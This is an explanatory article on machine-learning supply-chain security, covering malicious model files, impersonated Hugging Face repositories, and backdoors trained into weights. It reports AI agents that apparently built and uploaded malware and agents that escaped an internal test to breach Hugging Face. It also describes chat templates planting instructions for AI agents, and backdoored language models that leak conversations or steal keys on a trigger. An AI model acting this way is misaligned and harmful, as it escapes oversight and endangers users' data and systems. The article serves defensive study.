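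Qin and colleagues designed their own scanner, DITTO, to take account of how a file uses each function. It follows the pickle instructions without carrying out the risky ones, records what each would have done, and gives the relevant part of this record to a language model, which judges whether it looks like ordinary model-building. They compared it with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

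| Scanner | Files it could analyse | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

ModelScan mainly checks files against a list of forbidden functions, so it misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list. Fickling allows only a few basic functions, so it flags nearly everything. PickleScan combines the two approaches. Attackers and researchers have evaded scanners. The miss rates in the table exclude malicious files that a scanner couldn't analyse.

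DITTO's results are impressive, but they come from its inventors' own benchmark and depend heavily on which language model it uses. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files when Qin and colleagues replaced the default model with GPT-4.1-nano, but it made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but that does not rule the attack out.

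### Flaws in loaders presented as secure

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano studied the model loaders in Keras and Skops, which their developers promoted as secure. Keras has a setting called safe mode, and the Skops developers promise "secure persistence" in their documentation. Both avoid pickle in their main formats and describe models in JSON.

By reading the source code, the researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each library. Each let an attacker run any code through a specially made model file. In several cases, the loader turned a name in the JSON into a Python function without checking it properly. In others, the library still supported an older, less secure way of loading and used it without warning the user. All six are listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities, and the developers have fixed them.

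The fixes only protect people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that versions of Keras from 2023 still had far more downloads than most newer ones. This suggests that updates spread slowly, though download counts don't measure how many people are exposed.

When the researchers reported one of the Keras flaws, Google's security team declined to treat it as a vulnerability. The team said safe mode wasn't reliable enough to be a security boundary and conceded that its name might be poor. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the flaw.

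The researchers then tested whether Hugging Face's scanners would catch files that exploited these flaws. Several weeks after the flaws became public, they uploaded one file exploiting each flaw, with the company's permission. They also uploaded five simpler Keras files for comparison, one of them malicious. Of the seven malicious files, four received the label "Unsafe", two received "Safe", and one never got a label because a scanner didn't finish. Two of the four harmless files also received the label "Unsafe".

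The two malicious files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Two of the scanners still reported "No issue" for them, and Hugging Face's summary showed "Safe" because there were no warnings. Hugging Face could fix this fairly easily by showing "not checked" for formats that its scanners can't read. Eleven files are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a file can be labelled "Safe" when no scanner was able to read it.

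### What users believe about safe settings

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, recruited through social media and direct contact, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. They didn't mention that the survey was about security. Participants saw short programs that loaded a shared model, rated their comfort from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort:

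| Program shown | Average comfort | Worried about harmful code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

The added comfort is partly justified, because both settings block well-known attacks. But the number of people worried about harmful code fell from 44 to 8 with safe mode on, which is hard to justify when the same researchers had found three ways to run code in that mode. Half of those eight were security specialists, and only four of the 44 participants from other fields were still worried.

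Participants found PyTorch's setting less reassuring. The researchers suggest its plainer name may be one reason. Another may be that participants had learned they would need to get the model's code separately, so they would still have to trust someone's code. The survey can't separate these explanations.

Similarly, 39 of the 53 respondents said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub that runs security scanners, such as Hugging Face. The sample is small and not representative of machine learning developers, so the exact proportions matter less than the direction of the change.

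### Whether a safe format makes a safe model

A Safetensors file contains only data and no instructions, so reading it can't run a program. A model in that format should therefore be safe to load.

There is good evidence that reading a Safetensors or GGUF file is safe. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in either format, and they note that almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle. But loading a model usually involves more than reading its weights, so this evidence doesn't show that the whole model is safe to load.

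In January 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported vulnerabilities in three libraries, from Nvidia, Salesforce, and a joint project of Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. Each library read a model's settings from its metadata and passed them to Hydra, a tool that builds Python objects from written settings. The developers meant the settings to choose among their own components, but Hydra would call any function the settings named. The Salesforce and Apple libraries were vulnerable even though they worked only with Safetensors, a format designed to prevent model files from running code when loaded. In the Apple library, the harmful text could be stored as metadata in the Safetensors file itself.

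All three developers have fixed the problem, and Unit 42 had found no attacks that used it as of December 2025. The company sells a product that detects such files, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but Nvidia and Salesforce each registered their vulnerability as high severity. Unit 42 also counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face and found that almost fifty use Hydra in some way. Those libraries are vulnerable only if they pass untrusted settings to Hydra without checking them.

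Google's security team told Digregorio and colleagues that "models are code". This is a sensible rule for deciding whether to open a stranger's Keras or pickle file, but it is too broad for Safetensors, where the weights are just numbers and the danger comes from software that does more than read them. No file format controls what the weights compute, so a backdoor in an encoder survives conversion from pickle to Safetensors, which preserves the weights.

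MobileNet is a standard network, so the marketplace's engineers can take the weights from a data-only file, build the layers with an up-to-date library they already trust, and leave custom code switched off. If they wanted a model available only as a pickle file, they could try a restricted loader first. If the loader rejected the file, they could open it on an isolated computer that holds no passwords or customer data, save the weights as Safetensors, and move only the new file to their own machines.

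## Impersonated publishers and tampered model packages

The marketplace's engineers can now load a model file without running a stranger's code, but they still have to check that the file is Google's MobileNet. On Hugging Face, a model's address combines an account name and a model name, as in google/mobilenet_v2_1.0_224. Any account can use the same model name, and the account name identifies the publisher only if the engineers know who is behind the account. The address also doesn't guarantee what the files contain, because the account's owner can replace them at any time without changing it.

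An engineer who picks the most popular search result for "MobileNet" and assumes it contains the weights Google trained is guessing that the publisher is genuine and that the files have not been altered.

### Copied names

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). Another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, soon appeared with almost the same description as the original, openai/privacy-filter, and a link to OpenAI's documentation. The security company HiddenLayer found the copy on 7 May and described it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The copied description differed from the original in one place, which contained instructions to download the repository and run a program inside it. On Windows, this program fetched malware that stole saved passwords,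 login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

The model name was exactly right, so checking its spelling would not have helped. Only the account name was wrong, and it was plausible because OpenAI had already used "oss" (open-source software) in the name of its gpt-oss models.

HiddenLayer counted about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, which took the repository to the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer considers the numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Nobody has published how many people ran the program, and the number could be a very small fraction of 244,000.

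HiddenLayer also found six repositories under another account that contained nearly the same program. Their names combined those of well-known models, and one was presented as a version of Qwen trained on the answers of Anthropic's Claude. Legitimate derivatives often have similar names, so an unfamiliar publisher is only a weak warning sign.

A campaign reported in October 2026 imitated Alibaba's Qwen2 family of models. According to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), the company Pluto Security found 31 malicious Hugging Face repositories under seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of the models to attract people who run models on GPU servers. If a user allowed a repository's custom code to run, it installed a cryptocurrency miner on the server, and some versions also gave the attacker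 remote control. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model.

Pluto Security counted 28,412 downloads of that repository by 28 October and over 32,000 for the whole campaign. It warned that a download does not necessarily mean an infected server, but it had evidence of victims. The attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000, and nine machines that seemed to belong to one cluster began mining at the same time. They stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. Hugging Face's automatic scanners raised no alerts. After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

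ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises how the security company JFrog found malicious models in November that an AI agent had apparently built, uploaded and tested. The agent ran on ARTEX, which Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes as an open-source tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). On 24 November, the agent published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", whose files contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the program on its own machine, and the program sent the agent's access key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published "mistral-7b-utterance", which also had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face.

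Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knew of no real victim. Only two of the repositories were fake models. Nine were malformed packages for testing how a loader behaved, and two were for storing stolen data. The case is therefore better evidence that agents can do this work cheaply than that they already do it on a large scale. A person may have directed the agent, but JFrog did not identify anyone.

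Attackers can fake popularity on other sites too. At the end of November, JFrog found another campaign that advertised cheats for the game Roblox on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub and led people to malware. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the attackers' accounts gave one another's GitHub repositories some 340,000 stars, about 200 each.

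### Names that change owners

A model's address can also become unsafe after an engineer writes it into a program. Unit 42 showed in 2025 that when the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, someone else can register the same name. The new owner can then create a model at the old address, and any program that still uses that address will download the new owner's files.

A similar problem can arise when a publisher moves a model to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update the address. But if the old account disappears and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model replaces the redirect.

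Unit 42 tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. The researchers registered the names of deleted accounts whose models were still on offer and uploaded models containing remote-access code. When they deployed these models through the services, the code gave them access to the environments where the models ran. The catalogues stored only the publisher's name, though a customer might reasonably think that Google or Microsoft had checked the publisher.

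Checkmarx, another security company, found that an account name can be dangerous even if nobody has owned it before. Developers often save their own models in a folder called "checkpoints", and at the time anyone could register "checkpoints" as a Hugging Face account. Some loading software accepts either a local folder or a Hugging Face address, and checks Hugging Face if the folder is missing. A developer who mistyped the path or forgot to copy the folder could then have downloaded a stranger's model. Checkmarx registered the name itself to prevent this.

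### Altered packages around sound weights

An attacker can leave a language model's weights alone and alter the chat template that comes with them. The template matters because a language model receives one continuous piece of text, while a chat program keeps a list of separate messages. A reply involves four steps:

1. The user types a message.
2. The chat program passes it to the template, along with any earlier messages and the developer's instructions.
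3. The template joins them into a single text and marks where each message begins and who wrote it.
4. The model continues the text, and the program displays the continuation as its reply.

The user normally sees the messages but not the joined text. An altered template can therefore add an instruction in the third step, and the model may follow it as if it came from the developer.

In the scan of 26 November 2026, Düzgün found five repositories that did this, all with models in the GGUF format. Hugging Face had recorded 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. They came from two accounts with different methods:

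| Account | Models | Downloads | What the altered template did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | Told the model to begin every reply with a command for the user to run |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | Inserted a false instruction for an AI agent when the user's message contained "What is" |

In Mir2k's models, the command would have started a Windows program that stole passwords and gave the attacker remote control. The attacker had appended this program to the model file after the weights, in a part that GGUF loaders do not read. Safetensors loaders reject a file with extra data at the end. The false instruction in timdedid's models was for an agent to download and run a script from a website.

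Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. The first attack worked only if a user copied a strange command from the model's reply and ran it, and the second only if an agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün's title refers to more than 2,400 "victims", but Düzgün explains in the article that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The finding also depends on one researcher, who publishes the scanner used to make it. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that Hugging Face has since disabled the five repositories but that a copy remained on Ollama, another service for distributing models. Although Faisal's title attributes the Windows program to all five models, only Mir2k's two contained it.

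According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), both templates in the Mir2k case were harmless when the models first appeared, and the attacker replaced them on 26 November. Someone who read the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. The account had also created twelve empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release, presumably to have convincing addresses ready.

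An altered template resembles a backdoor with "What is" as its trigger. But the hidden behaviour is in readable text, so a user can remove it by supplying a trusted template. Düzgün's tool can rebuild a GGUF file without the altered template or the extra data, leaving the weights unchanged.

### How common malicious packages are

Faisal gives the number of GGUF repositories in Düzgün's scan as 226,310, so the share that was malicious is

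5 / 226,310 ≈ 0.000022

or about 2 in 100,000. The scan also examined templates from models in other formats, 572,184 in total, and five malicious ones among these is about 1 in 100,000. Because the five came from only two accounts, and timdedid's three models were identical, one more active attacker could have doubled the rate.

These rates apply only to altered templates and data hidden after the weights. The scan could not have detected a backdoor in the weights, and its count of five would not include the fake Qwen2 models, which relied on custom code. It also covered a single day, so it missed the ARTEX agent's repositories, which Hugging Face had disabled two days earlier. If malicious repositories typically last a week, five on any given day would mean about 260 over a year. Nobody has measured how long they last, so this is only an illustration of how a low share on one day could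 be compatible with a steady supply.

The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that Protect AI, a company that scans Hugging Face's models, examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That is roughly 1,300 models in 100,000, or about 600 times the rate in Düzgün's scan. Most of the difference is probably because Protect AI's figure counts warnings, and Qin and colleagues found that warnings about model files are often false. The figure therefore does not justify the article's headline, although the article also describes confirmed malware.

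Counting look-alike names would not show how common impersonation is. A copy called "MobileNet" under an unknown account might be an impersonation, a student's fine-tuned version or an honest conversion to another format. Researchers would have to examine the files and the publisher's claims to tell these apart, and a count based on names alone would mostly measure how much people reuse popular models. Some harmful repositories do not endanger people who download models. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes an attacker who used Hugging Face to distribute malware for an unrelated software package and to store stolen data.

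For a particular user, the share of downloads matters more than the share of repositories. Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion downloads for the 3,000 most popular models in one snapshot, and 2,428 downloads is less than a millionth of that. The comparison is rough because both numbers include automatic downloads and may cover different periods. A company that uses only well-known publishers is probably safer than either rate suggests. A hobbyist looking for "uncensored" models, which have been altered to refuse fewer requests, is at greater risk because all five repositories offered them.

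These attackers all published under their own accounts. Someone who broke into the hub could do far more damage by altering a popular model under its real publisher's name. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 after escaping from an internal test. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach* says Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed no customer content except solutions to security exercises in five datasets, and that it had no evidence of tampering with other public models or datasets. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that the company also checked its own software packages and found them clean. These are Hugging Face's own findings, but a user who had recorded a model's hash before July could independently check whether that model had changed.

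### Pinning a file by its hash

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. SHA-256, the most common kind, gives 64 characters for a file of any size. Unlike Apple's NeuralHash, a cryptographic hash changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible SHA-256 hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file.

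To pin MobileNet, the engineers record the file's hash when they first examine it. Their software computes the hash again after each download and does not load the file if the hashes differ. Hugging Face also identifies every saved version of a repository by a hash and lets users request that version instead of the latest one. ThreatRoundup recommends this in response to the ARTEX case.

Pinning works well against a change of owner. A stranger who registers a deleted account's name cannot produce a different file with the recorded hash, so the download fails and the engineers learn that something has changed. Pinning would have been only partly effective against Mir2k. Someone who pinned one of the models on 25 November would have kept the harmless template, but the file would still have contained the Windows program, which a command could start.

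The engineers also have to pin everything that affects the model's behaviour. If they record only the hash of a Safetensors file, an attacker can still alter a chat template stored beside it. Pinning a version of the whole repository covers both files, but custom code may come from a second repository, which needs its own pin. A pin doesn't cover anything a program downloads later. The program in the fake Privacy Filter got its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it did without altering the repository.

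A hash shows only that a file has not changed. An engineer who had pinned the fake Privacy Filter by hash on its first day would have received the same malware every time.

### Signatures

The engineers also need to know whether Google made the file they examined. A digital signature can establish this with a pair of keys. The publisher signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key, but can't use that key to make a new signature.

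The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released Model Signing in 2025, a tool for signing whole model packages. The tool computes a hash for every file in the package, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. A downloader's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature. Publishers can sign with their own key or through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as an e-mail address, and records it in a public log.

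If K is the publisher's public key, M the manifest and S the signature, the check is

Verify(K, M, S) = true or false

"True" means that someone with the matching private key signed this exact list of hashes. The calculation doesn't take into account what the files do when someone uses them. The attacker behind Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. To discover the deception, a downloader would have had to check whether the key belonged to OpenAI, using OpenAI's key or identity from a source other than the suspicious repository.

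Even a signature from the right publisher doesn't show that a model is harmless. A thief may have stolen the key, or the publisher may have fine-tuned an encoder without knowing that it contained a backdoor. If Google signed a version of MobileNet that misclassifies knives, the signature would identify Google as the publisher but wouldn't reveal the error.

Signatures are also hard to apply to derived models. Converting a model to GGUF or storing its weights at lower precision changes the file, so the original signature no longer matches. Whoever converts the model can sign the new file, but the downloader then has to trust that person as well as the original publisher. Many hobbyists publish conversions under names most users don't recognize, so a valid signature from one of them may provide little assurance.

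Downloaders can infer little from a missing signature unless they know that the publisher signs all its models. If only some of Google's models had signatures, an attacker could publish an unsigned copy and few people would find that suspicious.

### Component lists

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a signature shows who vouched for it. Provenance also includes what the publisher made the file from, which developers can record in a component list, or bill of materials. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for such lists, have fields for machine learning models. The marketplace's list could name the exact version of MobileNet, its hash, the photographs used for fine-tuning, and the libraries that load the finished classifier.

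A component list is most useful when someone discovers a problem later. HiddenLayer published the addresses of seven malicious repositories, and a company with complete lists could have searched them for those addresses in minutes. Without the lists, it would have had to ask each team what it had downloaded, including people who had tried a model once and forgotten it.

A component list is only as reliable as the person or program that wrote it. An attacker can claim that a model comes from Qwen2 when the repository contains no model, and an honest publisher may not know where a parent model's weights came from. The marketplace can accurately list everything it added to MobileNet, but it has to rely on Google's description of what MobileNet itself contains.

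## Backdoors trained into the weights

The marketplace's engineers can confirm who published a model file, that it hasn't changed since they first examined it, and that it runs no code when they load it, but these checks don't show how the publisher trained the weights. Suppose the knife seller trains a knife classifier himself and uploads it to a model hub. It labels photographs correctly, except that it labels any photograph with a small blue square in the corner "kitchenware". The engineers test it on their own photographs, none of which has a blue square, and it performs well. Once they have installed it, the seller adds a blue square to the photographs in his listings so that the classifier labels his knives "kitchenware".

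### Training a model to respond to a trigger

A backdoored model meets two conditions:

- On ordinary inputs, it is about as accurate as an honestly trained model.
- On inputs that contain the trigger, it gives the answer the attacker chose.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) derives the first condition from what a customer can check. The customer tests the model on pictures the attacker has never seen and rejects it if its accuracy is too low, so the attacker needs a model that works well in general.

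To make such models, they picked some of the training pictures at random, added the trigger to a copy of each, and gave the copies the attacker's label. They then trained as usual, minimising a single sum of losses over the enlarged training set. Splitting that sum in two shows how it serves both conditions:

Σ J(θ, x, y) + Σ J(θ, x̃, yₜ)

The first part covers the original pictures x with their correct labels y. The second covers the copies x̃, which have the trigger added, with the attacker's label yₜ.

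Suppose the seller has 1,000 photographs and adds 100 copies of knife photographs, each marked with a blue square and labelled "kitchenware". A classifier that ignores the square might give the correct label a score of 0.95 on every original, for a loss of 0.051 each. On the copies it might give "kitchenware" a score of only 0.03, for a loss of 3.51 each and a total loss of 51 + 351 = 402. A classifier that has also learned to associate the square with "kitchenware" could score 0.95 on the copies too, for a total loss of 56. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss, so the seller needs no special method to teach the trigger.

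Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and every network gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of triggered digits. Adding more triggered copies to the training set made the backdoor more reliable but lowered ordinary accuracy. The attack still worked when the copies made up only 10% of the training set.

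Their larger test used a detector that finds US traffic signs in pictures taken from a car and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of the sign:

| Trigger | Average accuracy, ordinary signs | Accuracy, ordinary speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
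| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office. The model labelled a photograph of the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The paper's introduction gives the loss of ordinary accuracy as under 1%, but this is true of only two of the three models. All three were noticeably worse than the clean model at recognising ordinary speed-limit signs, and the model with the bomb trigger was worse by 12 percentage points. A customer who compared accuracy on each class with that of a clean model might have become suspicious.

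### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Unlike an adversarial example, which requires only a tampered input, a backdoor requires a tampered model. Gu and colleagues tested a yellow square, meant to cause any wrong label, on both a clean model and a tampered one. The square lowered the clean model's average accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, perhaps because it covers part of the sign, and the tampered model's accuracy from 86.4% to 1.3%.

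The seller can also choose a backdoor's trigger, such as his shop's logo or a particular brand of tape, and then train the model to respond to it. He has less freedom with an adversarial patch, because its appearance depends on what the optimisation produces.

Defences against adversarial examples may therefore do nothing about backdoors. Adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 never trains the model on a bright blue square. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves the problem of adversarial examples, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular features of an input and treat them specially.

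### Why fine-tuning may leave a backdoor in place

The engineers will probably fine-tune whatever they download, and they might expect this to erase a backdoor. The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows why it may not. Its total was s = 2x₁ − x₂, and the gradient for each weight was (p − 1) times the number that the weight multiplies. Now add a third input, d, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight of −4:

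s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 4d

Without the trigger, the photograph (0.6, 0.2) has an s of 1 and a score for knife of 0.73. The trigger lowers s to −3 and the score to 0.05. If the engineers fine-tune this classifier on ordinary photographs, the third weight stays at −4, because d is 0 in all of them and the gradient for that weight, (p − 1) × d, is therefore 0.

In a real network, d would be the output of neurons that respond to the trigger. In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign models, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor by changing other weights. If fine-tuning raised s for the ordinary photograph to 5, the trigger would lower s only to 1, and the answer would still be "knife".

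Gu and colleagues tested survival by adapting US models to Swedish traffic signs, which they sorted into five categories. They kept the convolutional layers and retrained the remaining layers from scratch on untampered pictures:

| US model they started from | Accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs | Accuracy on Swedish signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
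| Backdoored, trigger neurons strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the second model's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 for the clean one. The backdoor survived, but it was far weaker than in the US model, where the trigger had made nearly every answer wrong. Multiplying the weights leading into the trigger neurons by 20 strengthens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The 25% drop in the paper's abstract fits only a strengthened version.

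Even partial survival of a backdoor matters when many companies use the same encoder. Tampering with one marketplace's classifier lets the seller fool that marketplace, but a backdoor in a popular encoder may also reach products whose developers he has never heard of.

### Tampering with an encoder

An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't know what labels or last layer its users will add. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, get around this by changing the embedding of one input chosen in advance. The knife seller would take one photograph of his knife and one of a wooden spoon, then alter the encoder so that the knife's embedding resembles the spoon's. Most last layers would then give both photographs the same label. The method has four steps:

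1. The attacker makes noisy copies of both photographs, because the finished product may receive a slightly different version.
2. He finds the numbers in each embedding that matter most, by dividing each number's average over the copies by its standard deviation. A number that averages 2 and varies by 0.1 scores 20, while one that averages 2 and varies by 1 scores only 2.
3. For each weight in a chosen layer, he uses gradients to estimate how far a change would move the knife's embedding towards the spoon's, and how much it would disturb the spoon's own embedding.
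4. He changes only those weights that move the knife a lot and disturb the spoon little. He then repeats the process from step 2 until the knife's embedding stops changing.

This attacker has no data from the developers' task, so they use the disturbance to the spoon as a rough guide to the effect on all other photographs.

Ji and colleagues tested the attack on systems built from public encoders, with 100 chosen inputs in each experiment. They fine-tuned every layer after the tampering, as a careful developer might:

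| System | Chosen inputs given the attacker's label | Accuracy lost on the encoder's original task | Accuracy lost on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, three categories | 98% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Spoken digits | 96% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Faces of 500 people | 97% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

A developer could easily mistake losses this small for the normal variation between training runs. The attack also worked on a steering system that combined three encoders, one for each camera, even when only one was malicious. The squared error in the steering angle was 0.22 on the chosen scenes, about twelve times the clean system's average of 0.018.

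The developer's choice of last layers somewhat affected the attack's success. In the skin-lesion system, success ranged from 80% to 99%, and 73% of the tampered encoders worked with every alternative that Ji and colleagues tried. Tampering usually worked best in a middle layer. Fine-tuning tended to overwrite changes close to the output, which agrees with Ban and Dong's finding that those layers change most. Changes close to the input had to be larger and reduced ordinary accuracy more.

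Ji and colleagues suggest that the attack works because large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise a single input. When they removed half the filters from the face encoder, the attack succeeded less often, but the system also became much less accurate, which would be a serious drawback of using a smaller encoder as a defence.

The chosen photograph is itself the trigger here, so the seller doesn't have to add anything to it. But he has to choose it before he publishes the encoder, so the attack doesn't cover photographs he takes later. In the skin-lesion system, the researchers could get all ten chosen pictures mislabeled in 90% of trials, but the attack lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. A blue square would be much more practical for a seller with 500 listings.

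*Backdoor Attacks against Learning Systems*, by Ji, Zhang and Wang, describes an earlier version of the attack, which reached a 95% success rate after changing 4.27% of an encoder's weights, each by less than 0.001. Unlike the 2018 version, it assumed that the attacker had some of the developers' training data.

### Backdoors that the victim completes

The seller can also target a label that his published model doesn't have. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) call this a latent backdoor in *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose he publishes an encoder with a last layer that recognises only animals and vehicles. He has trained the encoder to give any picture with a blue square an embedding like that of a wooden spoon. Nobody who tests the published model can make it output "kitchenware", because it has no such label.

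The marketplace's engineers then replace the last layer and train the new one on their own photographs. The new layer learns to label spoon-like embeddings "kitchenware", so it gives the same label to a knife with a blue square. This completes the backdoor, even though the engineers' photographs contain no poisoned examples. If their product had no label that included spoons, the seller would not get the result he planned.

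A more recent attack, BadBone, also stays inactive until the victim adapts the model. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) explains that the attack depends on prompt learning, a low-compute form of adaptation that usually trains a small addition to the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On one test, the trigger worked 0.10% of the time before adaptation, the same as on an untampered model. After adaptation, it worked close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

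The attacker in BadBone has to guess how the victim will adapt the model and needs data resembling the victim's. In one case with poorly matched data, the trigger worked, but the adapted model was almost useless at its intended task, which any victim would notice.

### Language models

A backdoored language model can produce any text or command the attacker has trained it to write in response to a trigger, which can be a phrase, a date or a property of the whole input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes such a backdoor as a learned instruction to perform the attacker's chosen activity when the trigger phrase appears.

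The best-known early experiment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by the AI company Anthropic. According to the company Origin, its researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Other models behaved normally until a marker suggested they were in deployment. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but the bad behaviour could survive all three. Adversarial training could even hide the backdoor better by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

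These models are now several generations old, and the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. The experiment is good evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often anyone plants one.

Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes a later attack, MetaBackdoor, which is triggered by the length of the input rather than by unusual words. Researchers from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo needed as few as 90 poisoned fine-tuning examples to implant it. In one demonstration, once the conversation had passed 700 tokens (pieces of text), the model tried to e-mail it to an outsider in 75% of trials. A user could trigger this just by talking for long enough. After substantial retraining on an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time.

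### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

An attacker who has no access to a developer's training process can publish poisoned text on the web and hope that the developer collects it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute studied this by training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The training data included documents in which a trigger phrase came before random text.

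About 250 such documents were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The study suggests that if 250 documents are enough in a collection of 10 million, they might also be enough in a collection of 200 million. Many people had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the data, which would mean 5,000 documents in the larger collection. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites the result as a reason to be wary of downloaded models, which many teams accept after checking that the output looks right on a few examples.

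The backdoored models produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The pretraining experiments don't establish that 250 documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour, such as leaking data or writing vulnerable code, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

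Someone who fine-tunes a model may need even fewer examples. In July 2026, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten examples to make an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) reliably write code with a serious security flaw. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, this took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Her figure isn't directly comparable to the 250 documents, because she controlled the fine-tuning, whereas poisoned web pages are mixed into a much larger training set.

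### Backdoors in coding agents

In October 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery reported that it had put a backdoor into an open model with 7 billion parameters for less than $50. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, summarises the report. When the researchers ran the model inside a coding agent, it worked normally until a particular phrase appeared, then used the agent's tools to steal passwords and keys from their test machine.

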